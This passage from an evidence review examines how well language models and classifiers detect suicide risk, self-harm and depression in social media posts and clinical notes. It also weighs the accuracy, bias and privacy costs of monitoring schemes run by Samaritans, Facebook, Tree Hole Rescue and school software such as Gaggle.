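Interpreting a post also requires knowing when something happened. BERT often confused memories of suicidal thoughts with current ones in the tweets Metzler and colleagues studied, but few experiments on posts test timing separately. The clearest evidence comes from medical records. Geulayov (2026), in *Detection of Self-Harm in Electronic Mental Health Records*, tested whether a language model could find and date self-harm in 1,352 clinical notes about 628 patients of an NHS mental health trust in Oxford. The model was the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, which Google lets others download and run themselves.

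Two experts labelled whether each note described an act of self-harm and, if so, whether the act took place within 90 days of the note, earlier, or at an unknown time. On 160 notes that both labelled independently, they agreed better on whether self-harm had occurred (kappa 0.86) than on when (0.71). The team refined Gemma's written instructions on 542 labelled notes and ran the final test on 268 others.

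| What the model had to identify | Gemma 3 F1 | Fine-tuned RoBERTa F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm present | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Within the last 90 days | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| More than 90 days earlier | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Time unknown | 0.39 | 0 |

The lower two rows are based on few cases, since only 90 of the 1,352 notes described older self-harm and 77 gave no clear time. RoBERTa was trained on twice as many labelled notes as Gemma's developers used, but still too few of these rare kinds. When the team asked only whether a note described recent self-harm, RoBERTa did better than Gemma, with an F1 of 0.81 for recent self-harm against 0.74.

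Gemma's errors show how much dating an episode depends on inference. It sometimes took vague phrases such as "a few weeks ago" to mean more than 90 days. It also labelled some old episodes as recent, even though the note gave a date, because the clinician had written about a current concern in the present tense. In other cases it failed to work out from a patient's age when an episode happened. Some notes were unclear enough that the experts had to deliberate over them.

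Posts should be harder to date than these notes. Clinicians write plainly about one patient and are trained to ask when something happened. People posting online needn't say when, and often write about an old crisis in the present tense to make it vivid. The study also counted only acts and left out thoughts of self-harm, which rarely have a date. Even correctly identifying an act within the last 90 days wouldn't show whether someone is in danger tonight, though it may call for follow-up care.

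### Gains against extra personal data

Every kind of context in these experiments requires more personal information, often about people other than the user. A teenager who donates a conversation also shares the friend's messages. To score one Reddit user, Shimgekar and colleagues' method maps the interactions of strangers up to three steps away and uses posts by ten of them, which raises F1 by 0.06. On the Dutch forum, nearly all of the improvement came from the first dozen or so posts and replies, so a longer history would mean protecting more data for little further improvement.

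The immediate conversation is probably the most worthwhile context to add. A moderator worried about a post would read the replies anyway, and in the Instagram study they greatly reduced confusion over whose experience a message described. Software could wait to fetch them until a post had raised concern. But a system that uses long histories and social networks to find people who have disclosed nothing has to monitor everyone. Shimgekar and colleagues acknowledge that their method may infer a risk that someone has deliberately kept private, and that users who know this might change what they write or stop posting.

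Blum and colleagues set three conditions for such early warnings: the predictions must be precise enough, they must respect privacy norms, and acting on them must reduce harm. They tested only the first, and the results are not encouraging. EARLY-SIB found 71% of the young people who went on to post about suicide, but only one in ten of those it flagged went on to do so. On this forum, that means finding about 200 young people and wrongly flagging about 1,800 others. The researchers accept this trade-off because they consider a missed case far worse than a false alarm. That is harder to defend if a flag lets parents or a school see a teenager's history.

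Running the software locally limits who can see the data. The Oxford notes never left the trust's own systems, and the CLPsych 2025 organisers barred teams from sending posts to outside companies' models. But a local model can still infer something that a person chose not to tell anyone, and platforms that monitor users at scale face wider questions of consent.

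## Studies that compare posts with questionnaires and medical records

Software could label every post as a careful reader would and still be wrong about the people who wrote them. To test for that, researchers recruit volunteers who share their social media data and also complete a questionnaire or give access to their medical records. A model scores each volunteer from the posts alone, and the researchers check whether those with high scores are the ones whose questionnaires or records indicate that they are unwell.

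Such studies were rare in the review by He and colleagues, probably because they are slow and depend on people's consent. Questionnaires and medical records can also be wrong. People may hide suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire, and a medical record contains only the conditions that a doctor noticed and wrote down, so even an excellent model would sometimes disagree with them.

### High scores for posts, moderate scores for people

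*Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?* (García-Martínez, López-del Hoyo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies published between 2017 and 2026. The review assessed each study with PROBAST+AI, a checklist for prediction models that covers the choice of participants, the information given to the model, the definition of the outcome and the statistical analysis. Thirteen studies had a high risk of bias, and the risk was unclear in the other five. A high risk means that flaws in the design could have distorted the results, usually by making the model look better than it is. The most common weakness was the analysis, with problems such as small samples, no test on independent data, or information leaking from the training set into the test set.

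The review left out conference papers and models that used no psychological information, such as signs of loneliness or negative emotion, so it covers only part of the field, but it does include both kinds of study. The first row of this table shows ECHO-Net (Gharat, Manivel and Prakash, 2026), a model tested on labelled texts. The other rows show studies that compare people's posts with their questionnaire answers.

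| What the model sorted | Source of the right answer | True cases | AUC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57,306 texts, mostly from Twitter and collections of suicidal writing | Existing labels on the texts | About half | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Weibo users who had communicated about suicide there | Suicide Probability Scale | 51 of 117 | 0.61 | 0.58 | Not given |
| Instagram users in Hawaii | Survey questions on current suicidal thoughts | 33 of 142 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
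| Facebook users, from their images | C-SSRS | 92 of 841 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Facebook users, from their words | C-SSRS | 361 of 1,002 | 0.62 to 0.75 | Not given | Not given |
| Twitter users in two surveys, scored by the SAIPH model | One question about suicidal thoughts | Few | 0.80 | Not given | Not given |

The people-based studies did better on the checklist, though they are imperfect. Four of the five studies with an unclear risk of bias are in the table's last five rows, and ECHO-Net's risk was high. García-Martínez and colleagues also asked whether each study's participants and outcome matched the question of who is at risk. Only two of the 18 studies raised little concern about this: the Weibo study (AUC 0.61) and the test of SAIPH in two surveys (AUC 0.80).

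### Why the figures fall

People who label posts usually have only the text to go on, so the text contains nearly everything a model needs to reproduce their labels. But a questionnaire can identify someone as suicidal who has posted only about football, and better interpretation of the posts can't recover information they don't contain.

Results also depend on who is in the comparison group. About half of ECHO-Net's texts were suicidal, and many came from collections of such writing, so the suicidal and non-suicidal texts probably differed in topic and style. In the surveys, people with and without suicidal thoughts were ordinary users of the same platform, and most of what either group wrote had nothing to do with suicide. The posts and the questionnaire may also cover different periods, as when a model summarises a year of posts but the questionnaire asks about the past week.

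The rows are still not strictly comparable. A case is someone with current suicidal thoughts in one study and someone with a high score on a broader scale in another. The Weibo model had an especially hard task because everyone it classified had already communicated about suicide. The samples are also small. The Hawaii study by Vongtangton and Goebert (2026) had 33 cases among 142 people, so its true AUC could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.66 to 0.86. They also picked the best of six classifiers on the same data.

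Precision depends partly on how common cases are. Badian and colleagues (2024), who used images, and the Hawaii team, who used Instagram, both found about half of the people at risk. Precision was 0.30 for the images and 0.65 for Instagram, but cases were twice as common in the Hawaii sample. At the Hawaii rate, precision for the images would have been about 0.48, so around half of the gap comes from the samples rather than the models.

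Two studies used the same 52 teenagers on Instagram but tested their models differently. Nearly all the teenagers had a history of suicidal thoughts, and the models had to identify those with acute ones, which is close to what a clinician might want to know. The first team reported a recall of 0.84 and a specificity of 0.56, but tested its model on the same people it had used to fit it. The second team combined many models, tested them on teenagers left out of the fitting in turn, and reported an AUC of 0.755. The review counts these as two of its 18 studies, but they add only one small sample.

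### How often people at risk write about suicide

For *Deep neural networks detect suicide risk from textual facebook posts* (2020), Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues recruited adults in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks. The participants completed the C-SSRS and seven other questionnaires and shared up to a year of Facebook posts. Of the 1,002 people in the final sample, 361 reported at least a wish to be dead or suicidal thoughts. The researchers classed 132 of these as high risk because they also reported a method, an intention or a plan. The researchers attribute these high rates to the site's users having more mental health problems than the general population.

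The software converted each post into a list of 1,024 numbers and then averaged the lists, so that a person with $n$ posts had one list

$$v_{\text{person}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_{\text{post } i}$$

The average participant had about 82 posts, so each post contributed little more than 1% of the final list. This method can detect a person's general tone, but it is poorly suited to detecting one serious disclosure.

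The team compared two models. One learned to predict the C-SSRS result directly from the posts, and reached an AUC of 0.62 for any risk and 0.63 for high risk. The other also learned, during training, to predict each person's personality traits, loneliness, worry, depression and anxiety. In testing it received only posts, like the first, but reached an AUC of 0.75 for any risk and 0.70 for high risk. The extra training seems to have helped the model find useful patterns, though less so for people at high risk. The reported margins of error are small because they describe variation across five random splits of the same 1,002 people. Each test group had only about 20 people at high risk, so the true uncertainty is larger.

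Ophir and colleagues searched the posts of the 33 people at risk whom the second model had correctly identified in its best run. They found 72 uses of "suicide", "kill" and "die" in all their forms, only one of them in a message directly about suicide. The others included complaints about back pain and cheerful exaggeration about a holiday. The most explicit phrase, a wish to die, was a complaint about cramps. A keyword filter would have flagged some of the people at risk because of posts that were not about suicide.

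The participants could have disclosed suicidal thoughts in words the search did not cover, and the search did not include people at risk whom the model missed. The model seems to have relied on broader differences in language. The words most typical of the 33 were about sadness, anger, pain and hospitals, and included many swear words. The words most typical of people correctly classed as not at risk were about family, celebrations and religion.

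Some of these differences may reflect age or income more than state of mind. People at risk were 3.7 years younger on average and had lower incomes. If ages in both groups are roughly normally distributed, the standardised age difference of $d = 0.32$ corresponds to an AUC of $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.59$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Age alone would therefore have predicted risk nearly as well as the simpler model did from a year of posts. The second model did clearly better, but the article doesn't report how much it added to age and income.

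The Weibo study by Cheng and colleagues (2017) gives a more direct estimate of how often people at risk write about suicide. Of its 976 participants, 190 had a high score on the Suicide Probability Scale. Only 51 of those 190 had communicated about suicide on Weibo, so a perfect detector of such messages would have missed the other 139 (73%). Another 66 people had communicated about suicide without scoring high. Explicit messages were still informative, since 44% of the people who sent them had high scores, compared with 19% of all participants.

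People can also conceal suicidal thoughts from someone who asks. Among patients who died by suicide in hospital or soon after leaving, 78% had denied suicidal thoughts in their last recorded communications (Busch, Fawcett and Jacobs, 2003). *A machine learning approach predicts future risk to suicidal ideation* (Roy, Nikolitch and colleagues, 2020) also cites evidence that only a small share of people who died by suicide had reported suicidal thoughts beforehand.

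The 78% figure covers only people who died by suicide, so it doesn't measure the risk among all patients who deny suicidal thoughts, most of whom do not die by suicide. It also comes from conversations with hospital staff, where admitting to such thoughts could delay a patient's discharge. Some people tell strangers online what they would never tell a nurse, so we can't conclude that 78% of people close to suicide would post nothing about it. But if people often hide suicidal thoughts when asked directly, a timeline that doesn't mention suicide is weak evidence that its owner is safe.

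Denial also affects the studies' results. If some participants hid their thoughts on the questionnaire, the researchers would have counted a model's correct flags of those people as false alarms.

### SAIPH, from tweets to surveys

Roy and colleagues developed a model called SAIPH (Suicide Artificial Intelligence Prediction Heuristic). Small neural networks score each tweet for signs of stress, loneliness, hopelessness, insomnia, depression, anxiety and the feeling of being a burden, and another program scores how positive or negative the tweet is. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, then turns these scores into a single estimate of risk.

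Roy and colleagues trained SAIPH on 283 people who had tweeted about their own suicidal thoughts and 2,655 who had not. They tested it on another 277 people who had and 2,961 who had not, using only tweets from at least a day before the person expressed the thoughts. The AUC was 0.88, and at the best threshold the recall was 80% and the specificity 79%. But the cases were people who had tweeted about suicidal thoughts, so the test measured how well SAIPH predicts such a tweet. The AUC was 0.90 for people who had tweeted such thoughts repeatedly and 0.80 for those who had done so once. The researchers acknowledge that traces of earlier disclosures may have made the first group easier to identify, even though they excluded the week after each disclosure.

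The team also tested whether SAIPH could tell when someone was at risk. When a person's number of high-scoring tweets rose above their own usual level, the odds that they would tweet about suicidal thoughts in the next 10 days were about seven times higher. In the tweets of eight or nine celebrities who had died by suicide (the paper gives both numbers), such peaks were most consistent about 20 days before death. There was no comparison group of living celebrities, so we can't tell how often similar peaks pass without harm.

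*Machine Learning–Based Suicide Risk Prediction Model for Suicidal Trajectory on Social Media* (Kaminsky, McQuaid and colleagues, 2024) compared SAIPH's results with questionnaire answers rather than with tweets. The group that had developed SAIPH applied it to 159 Canadian students and 307 other Canadians who had agreed to share their Twitter data and had answered a depression questionnaire. Each questionnaire had one question about suicidal thoughts in the past week, scored from 0 to 3. The AUCs ranged from 0.71 to 0.87, and the combined AUC for people who gave the highest answer was 0.80.

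SAIPH therefore still had some predictive value when the outcome was a questionnaire answer instead of a tweet, which is a better result than most models in this field can show. But the 0.80 is uncertain because few people gave high answers, and some of them had tweeted so little around that time that the researchers had to estimate their missing scores. Kaminsky and colleagues warn that the AUCs come from small samples. The two questionnaires also defined the highest answer differently. On the students' questionnaire it was a wish to kill oneself given the chance, and on the other it could mean frequent detailed thoughts, a plan or an attempt.

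The more cautious main analysis found that SAIPH scores tracked suicidal thoughts better in people who tweeted more. The researchers tried many time windows without correcting for the number of tests, which makes chance findings more likely. Scores were related to perceived stress but not to depression or anxiety, so SAIPH may partly measure how stressed someone sounds. In people who answered the survey more than once, changes in the score over two weeks or less were weakly related to changes in suicidal thoughts (correlation of 0.27).

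Kaminsky and colleagues then used the SAIPH score as the outcome. Average scores fell over the three weeks after the tweets for people whose tweets about suicidal thoughts received replies within 72 hours (63 tweets), and showed no clear change for those whose tweets received none (408 tweets). Replies may well help, but the two groups may have differed from the start, and their average scores in the last week were 0.72 and 0.74. The score is only weakly linked to people's own accounts, so a difference this small is little evidence that anyone felt better.

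### Depression in medical records

Medical records avoid one weakness of questionnaires because a clinician makes the diagnosis. *Facebook Language Predicts Depression in Medical Records* (Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues, 2018) studied 683 patients of a large city emergency department who had agreed to share their Facebook posts and medical records. Of these, 114 had a recorded diagnosis of depression. The researchers compared each of them with five patients who had no such diagnosis, to mimic how common depression is in the population, according to Privacy International's summary.

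The model reached an AUC of 0.69 using posts written before the first recorded diagnosis. It reached 0.72 using only posts from the six months before the diagnosis, for patients who had posted enough. In their announcement, reproduced in *Social Impact of Psychological Research on Well-Being Shared in Social Media*, the researchers called the method a "rough" screening technology.

Eichstaedt and colleagues also point out that screening questionnaires agree with medical records about equally well. That makes the model's score of 0.69 look better, but gaps in the records affect both comparisons. If doctors had missed depression in some of the comparison group, the model's correct detections would count as errors. The date of a diagnosis also doesn't show when an illness began, which matters for claims that posts reveal depression months in advance. For this reason, Owen (2024), in *AI for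 Analyzing Mental Health Disorders Among Social Media Users*, calls for larger datasets with precise diagnosis dates.

Later work suggests that the link between posts and health records is real but modest. *Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts* (2019) covered 999 patients and 21 kinds of illness. Facebook language improved on demographic information in predicting 18 of them, with some of the strongest results for mental health conditions. *Variability in Language used on Social Media prior to Hospital Visits* (2020) compared what people wrote before a hospital visit with what they wrote at other times. The AUC was 0.64 for emergency visits and 0.70 for hospital admissions, and anxious and depressed language increased in the month before. Because this design looks for change in the same people, it is less open to the objection about age and income. But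 the visits were for any medical reason, so the result is only indirect evidence about mental health.

Analyzing the language of people's posts can predict depression only slightly better than knowing their age and gender. In *Head versus heart* (2022), a model given only age and gender predicted people's depression scores with a correlation of 0.25. A model given their Facebook posts reached 0.31, and one given both reached 0.32.

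Unlike most clinical information, posts are written without anyone asking the writer a question. *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry* (2025) describes promising results from asking people about their mood, letting them answer in their own words, and scoring the answers with software. This would not help with someone determined to hide how they feel, but it avoids guessing at mood from posts about other things.

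### Training on self-disclosure, testing on patients

Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, tested whether models trained on the convenient labels described earlier could identify schizophrenia in real patients. The labels were based on online affiliation with the condition, public statements of a diagnosis, or statements that experts had judged to be genuine. All the models did well on held-back data of the kind they had trained on, but poorly on patients whose diagnoses clinicians had confirmed.

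The likely reason for the drop is that people who discuss schizophrenia publicly differ from most people who have it. They may be campaigners, or further into recovery, and a model can learn to recognise their way of writing. The same could easily happen with depression, where many datasets rely on public statements of a diagnosis, but the experiment doesn't measure how large the drop would be for depression or suicidal thoughts. The models of 2019 were much weaker than today's, but better models would not by themselves remove this problem, since a more capable model can learn the wrong pattern more thoroughly.

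Some of the same researchers then trained models on data from patients. In *Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness utilizing language and images*, Birnbaum, Norel and colleagues (2020) collected about 3.4 million Facebook messages from 223 people: 79 with schizophrenia or a related disorder, 74 with a mood disorder (mostly major depression), and 70 healthy volunteers. The messages were private, so they were probably less guarded than public posts. The patients' messages came from the 18 months before their first psychiatric hospitalisation.

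The model's AUC was 0.77 for telling people with mood disorders from healthy volunteers, 0.76 for telling people with schizophrenia from healthy volunteers, and 0.72 for telling the two illnesses apart. When it had to choose among all three groups, it was right a little over half the time. Its errors made some clinical sense. It repeatedly classed eight people with schizophrenia-type disorders as having a mood disorder, and the records of seven of them described significant mood symptoms.

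These tests are fairer than most, but telling hospital patients from healthy volunteers is still easier than sorting people who all have some symptoms, as a clinic must. The groups also differed in sex and race. Two-thirds of the people with schizophrenia were male and half were Black, while most of the healthy volunteers were female and one in seven was Black. The researchers found no link between these characteristics and the language of either group, but they could have missed one because each group had fewer than 80 people.

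### Depression language in Black and White users

Most studies report a single score, which doesn't show whether a model works equally well for everyone. *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 868 adults in the United States, half Black and half White, matched on age and gender. Each completed the PHQ-9, a nine-question measure of depression severity, and shared their Facebook posts. The researchers trained one model on each group and tested both models on both groups. The table gives the correlation between predicted and reported severity, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

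| | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on White participants | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Trained on Black participants | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The best model accounted for about 15% of the variation in severity among White participants and less than 2% among Black participants. Training on Black participants didn't help, although a common explanation for such gaps is that the training data included too few people from one group. Using BERT to represent the posts gave the same pattern, with slightly lower figures.

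Individual language markers of depression failed in the same way. White participants with more severe depression used "I", "me" and "my" more often, and wrote more about despair, worthlessness and not belonging. Among Black participants, neither these words nor these themes varied with severity. Black participants also used first-person words more often than White participants overall, so a model that treats such words as a warning sign could overestimate depression in Black users who are well and still fail to identify those who are ill.

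The researchers suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in words and features they did not examine, such as tone of voice. De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, replied that the results may have more to do with Facebook, where posts are public and people who already face prejudice have reason to show signs of mental illness only in private. He also noted that the models were old, and that newer ones were trained on far more text, probably including more by Black writers. Rai told Penn Today that stigma or a shortage of data could explain the results.

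These explanations call for different remedies. If the models caused the gap, a current language model run on the same posts should close much of it. If people held back in public, the gap would remain, and private messages or direct questions would work better. Either way, the existing models aren't safe to use on Black patients, and De Freitas's point about stigma suggests that even a much better model could miss these patients if it read only public posts.

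First-person pronouns are also a weaker sign of depression in some other languages and settings. *Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis* (2023) found that they were not an important sign on Weibo, partly because writers there often leave them out. Korean speakers also commonly omit them, and in a 2025 study of Korean speech, *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression*, they were unrelated to depression severity. Even in one group, the link between language and symptoms can depend on the subject. In *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features of Negative but Not Positive Autobiographical Narratives* (2026), young adults wrote about their memories, and their language tracked their symptoms only when the memories were bad.

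### People missing from the samples

Fewer than half of the 18 studies in García-Martínez and colleagues' review directly reported basic details such as age and gender. In those that reported gender, most participants were usually women, and one study included only women. Women report more suicidal thoughts and attempts, but men are much more likely to die by suicide, so these models have generally been trained on less data from the group in which most suicides occur.

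People who post little are missing too. In Ophir and colleagues' study, 1,985 people passed the checks on their answers, but the researchers had to exclude 335 who had posted nothing and 648 who had fewer than 10 posts. The published accuracy therefore applies to about half of those people. The larger of the two Canadian surveys, which was open to anyone aged 12 or over, had 4,298 participants, of whom 307 both used Twitter and agreed to share their data. A health service that relied on such a model would have no score for most of its patients, and it could not tell from a missing score whether a patient was well.

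## Monitoring by charities, platforms and schools

Charities, platforms and schools often run classifiers on the writing of people who, unlike the volunteers in the questionnaire studies, have not agreed to it. A flag can lead to an email to one of the person's followers, a police visit or a stay in a psychiatric hospital. News reports and the organisations' own statements describe some of these consequences, but rarely give enough information to calculate an error rate.

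### Samaritans Radar

Samaritans, a British charity best known for its telephone helpline, launched a free Twitter tool called Radar on 29 October 2014. Anyone could subscribe. Radar searched the public tweets of everyone a subscriber followed for phrases that suggested distress, then emailed the subscriber a link to any matching tweet and advice on offering support. The charity wanted to give people a second chance to see friends' tweets they had missed. It suspended Radar after nine days and closed it for good in March 2015.

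The phrases came from research at Cardiff University, according to the university's *Collaborative Online Social Media Observatory contributes to potentially life-saving mobile app* (2014). False alarms were likely because few of the tweets the Cardiff team collected showed suicidal intent.

Journalists soon found false alarms from Samaritans' Radar. A reporter set one off with a deliberate joke for The Register's *Yes, Samaritans, the law does apply to you* (2014). Hardman, in *Good Samaritans or sinister surveillance?*, described an alert about a tweet that plainly didn't worry her, and predicted that Radar would send another whenever a politician warned a party against electoral self-harm. Samaritans conceded that Radar was not yet good at sarcasm and jokes, according to How We Get To Next's *Together in Public*.

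The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, wrote to the charity about Radar in December 2014. Its letter, reproduced in full in Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015), cites media figures suggesting that only 4% of the alerts were genuine, or 24 irrelevant emails for every useful one. The figure is rough, because the letter doesn't explain who checked the alerts or what they counted as genuine.

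A precision of 4% might be tolerable if a false alarm only led someone to glance at a tweet. Hardman similarly wrote that the one person whose crisis came to light would probably be grateful. But anyone who followed a public account could receive Radar's alerts about it, and Radar could not distinguish friends from stalkers. People with mental health problems objected that it would show abusers when their targets were at their lowest. A more accurate classifier would have made this problem worse, because a correct alert is more useful to an abuser than a false one.

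### Consent and public tweets

By 2 November, Radar had 3,000 subscribers and was reportedly tracking 1.64 million accounts, about 550 per subscriber, according to Engadget's *Why Samaritans' app to spot depressed tweets does more harm than good* (2014). Nobody notified the account holders. To opt out, they had to hear about Radar and write to the charity, which would add them to a "whitelist" it had originally set up for organisations.

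Samaritans argued that the tweets were public and that subscribers could have seen them anyway. Critics replied that people judge privacy by who is likely to read a tweet, not by who could. Someone with few followers who tweets in the middle of the night can reasonably expect almost nobody to notice, but Radar could alert subscribers to the tweet. Responsible Data's *Mental health-related alerts from Twitter* (2016), a case study of the project, adds that the designers seem to have treated any negative tweet as a cry for help, although many people were only saying how they felt.

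Some users expected to censor themselves if Radar continued. That could have cut them off from the support they found on Twitter, and it would have left the software with fewer honest tweets to scan. The regulator concluded that Radar risked causing distress and was unlikely to comply with data protection law. It also noted that most of the people who had tested Radar were connected to the project, and that no complaint showed that anyone had suffered damage while Radar was running.

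These reactions help explain why some users reject monitoring, but they don't show how many do. The people who wrote blog posts and signed a petition against Radar chose to speak up, while others in the charity sector praised it. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, reports the objection that tweets are personal expression even on a public platform, and that the people who wrote them had not consented to a programme like Radar, however well meant. Samaritans apologised and spent six months asking people for their views on emotional support online, a consultation that would have been more useful before the launch.

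### From a score to a police visit

In 2017, Facebook, now called Meta, began using software to find posts by people at risk. Unlike Samaritans, the company could review posts before acting on them. Its engineers had first tried keyword lists, but these also caught people joking that they had so much homework they wanted to kill themselves (Facebook, 2018).

*How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018) reports that Facebook's first machine-learning model sent reviewers too many harmless posts to be useful. The team had few genuine examples to train it on, and was contrasting them with every other kind of post on Facebook. The engineers then contrasted them with posts that users had reported as worrying but reviewers had judged harmless, which worked better. Many of these were jokes like the one about homework, so the model had to learn how they differed from real disclosures. The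 popular forum-based benchmark instead contrasts posts about suicide with teenagers' general chat.

The system that the engineers described in 2018 worked in five steps:

1. One set of classifiers scored the words of a post, and another scored the comments under it. The simplest gave each short run of words a weight according to how much more often it appeared in suicidal posts than in others.
2. A random forest combined these scores with other information, such as the time of day and the day of the week. If the result was high enough, the post went to a reviewer.
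3. A trained member of staff read the post and decided whether the writer might be at risk.
4. If so, Facebook showed the writer helpline numbers and suggestions for contacting a friend.
5. If the danger seemed imminent, staff could ask the local authorities to visit the person, which Facebook calls a "wellness check".

Posts that users reported went through the same review. According to *Suicide prevention*, Meta's current description, a person still decides whether to contact the emergency services.

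Comments helped to separate urgent cases from others. When someone was in imminent danger, friends tended to ask where the person was or whether anyone had heard from them, while less urgent posts attracted offers to talk. Replies helped in the Instagram experiment for the same reason, but in both cases this information is missing when nobody answers.

The training labels were the reviewers' own decisions under Facebook's content rules, so the model learned to predict those decisions. The company had no clinical assessment to compare them with. Dan Muriello, one of the engineers, told Card that the team was not trying to make a diagnosis. In 2021 the company added a similar notice to its articles about the system.

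### What Meta has counted

The company has released several counts of what followed. They came, in order, from Facebook's *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017), Card, MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018), and Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026).

| Period | What the company counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| One month in autumn 2017 | Wellness checks after software found a post | Over 100 |
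| From the 2017 launch to September 2018 | Wellness checks after software found a post | Over 1,000 |
| Year to November 2018 | Reports to emergency responders after software found a post | 3,500 |
| 2025 | Referrals to emergency services about posts suggesting a credible suicide risk | Over 19,000 |

The last figure is about 52 referrals a day, compared with about 10 a day in 2018. But the 2018 count left out cases that users reported, while the 2025 count seems to cover every case that came to Meta's attention, so the increase is weak evidence that the software improved. Even the two 2018 figures seem to count different things, since they were published only two months apart.

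None of the four statements gives the number of visits that found someone in danger, or the number that frightened a person who had been joking. The 2018 articles also omit how many flagged posts the reviewers dismissed. Facebook could easily have counted these, because a reviewer made a decision about each post, and the count would give the software's precision as judged by reviewers. Fortune (2017) reported at the launch that Facebook had disclosed few technical details, and the company's later articles explained the method much better than the results.

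### Why nobody knows how many cases the software misses

Recall is much harder to measure than precision, because missed cases leave no record. Mosseri, the head of Instagram, reported in *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe* (2020) that the company's technology had detected more than 80% of the accounts it escalated to local organisations and emergency services in the United States between August and October 2020. This figure is the software's share of the cases that somebody found, so it isn't recall, which would also have to count the cases nobody found.

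Suppose that the company escalated 1,000 accounts, 800 found by software and 200 reported by users. The software's recall was 80% if nobody else was in danger, but 20% (800 of 4,000) if another 3,000 people in danger had posted about it unnoticed, and the company would publish the same figure in both cases.

Ecologists face a similar problem when they count animals they can't see, and they estimate the total from the overlap between two separate searches. If software finds $n_1$ cases, users report $n_2$, and $m$ cases appear in both groups, the estimated total is

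$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

If software found 800 cases, users reported 400 and 200 were in both groups, the estimated total would be 1,600 and the software's estimated recall would be 50%. But the formula assumes that the two searches are independent, and Facebook's were not. Worried comments from friends raised a post's score, and the same friends were likely to report it. Both methods would tend to miss a lonely person whose post nobody read, so the formula would underestimate the number of missed cases.

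A company could instead ask reviewers to read a random sample of the posts its software had ignored. Genuine disclosures are so rare that the sample would have to be very large. Even then, the reviewers would find only people who had written something worrying. To learn how many users later attempted suicide, the company would need medical and death records, which raise privacy problems. The engineers acknowledged in 2018 that their classifier missed some posts expressing suicidal thoughts.

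### A different response in the European Union

Facebook did not extend the full system to the EU. In 2019 and 2020, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Facebook's lead EU regulator, questioned whether the company had adequate safeguards and a lawful basis for processing such sensitive data, The Journal reported. Helen Dixon, who then led the commission, said Facebook had not consulted public health authorities about the plan, according to Newstalk.

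In November 2020 the company introduced a limited version of its software for Facebook and Instagram in the EU. The software could make a post about suicide or self-harm less visible, and could delete it when very confident that it broke the rules, but could not send it to a reviewer. The same restriction applied in the UK until April 2022, when the company began sending posts found by the software there to reviewers. After that, the restriction remained only in the EU.

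This arrangement protected people from having strangers assess their mental health and protected other users from upsetting content. But software could also hide a person's post without anyone offering them help and, judging by the tests on memes, could hide harmless jokes too. Daniel Reidenberg, who runs a suicide prevention charity and whose comments Meta publishes, argues that removing someone's expression of pain can mean losing a chance to save their life.

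### Volunteers on Weibo

In China, a project called Tree Hole Rescue uses software to search Weibo for posts that suggest a risk of suicide, and volunteers then try to reach the writers, their families or the police. Huang Zhisheng, a computer scientist in Amsterdam, started the project in 2018. By its own count, it had prevented several hundred suicides by the end of 2019.

A volunteer may know that a person replied, or that the police found them alive, but cannot know whether that person would otherwise have died. Most people who have suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide, so volunteers probably saved far fewer people than they reached in time. The contact may still have been welcome, and some of these people were probably in real danger. A count of rescues also leaves out people the volunteers could not trace and those whose posts the software missed.

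### School accounts and devices

Many American schools use software that monitors what students write on school accounts and devices. Roughly 1,500 school districts with about six million students use one such product, Gaggle, according to an investigation by the Associated Press and The Seattle Times published in Fortune (2025). A competitor, GoGuardian, had more than 7,000 schools or districts as customers in 2021. The software flags signs of bullying and violence as well as self-harm and suicide.

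Companies do not disclose their false-alert rates, but some schools have their own records. Gaggle sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in 10 months. School officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues, according to an Associated Press analysis published by Fortune (2025). More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework.

Roughly one alert in three was therefore worth attention, a much better rate than the 4% cited for Radar. The two figures are hard to compare, however, because Gaggle's alerts covered many problems, including suspected nudity in a photography class's work. The homework alerts are a clear case of mention mistaken for use, since students write about violence and death in assigned stories and essays.

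Between October 2023 and October 2024, Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 students in Vancouver, Washington, about 10% of the district's enrolment. At one arts school, it flagged about one in four students, according to The Lewiston Tribune (2025). The Hechinger Report described a student there who had to see the principal because of a mildly violent scene in a short story. She said she was glad the school was being careful, but that it could be "a bit much".

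School officials argue that even a false alarm can be useful. Chele Pierce, a counsellor in the district, said that an alert gave her the chance to meet a student she might not have known and build a relationship. This defence is reasonable if only a friendly conversation follows. It would be more convincing with evidence that students were willing to confide in a counsellor after such a meeting, since some may decide to write less openly.

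Other interventions are much harder to undo. WUWF's *Students have been called to the office* (2025) reports that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts in Polk County, Florida, led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations over four years. That is about one for every seven alerts. The hospitalisations took place under the Baker Act, the state's law on emergency psychiatric care. Critics told reporters that such interventions often result from offhand remarks and can traumatise students.

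The count doesn't show whether hospitalising the 72 students was justified. Some may have been in serious danger, and others may have been joking. Researchers would need to know what doctors concluded after examining the students and how they fared afterwards. Polk County's district did not comment to reporters. Alert counts may not be comparable across districts, since Lawrence received more than twice as many in 10 months as Polk County did in four years.

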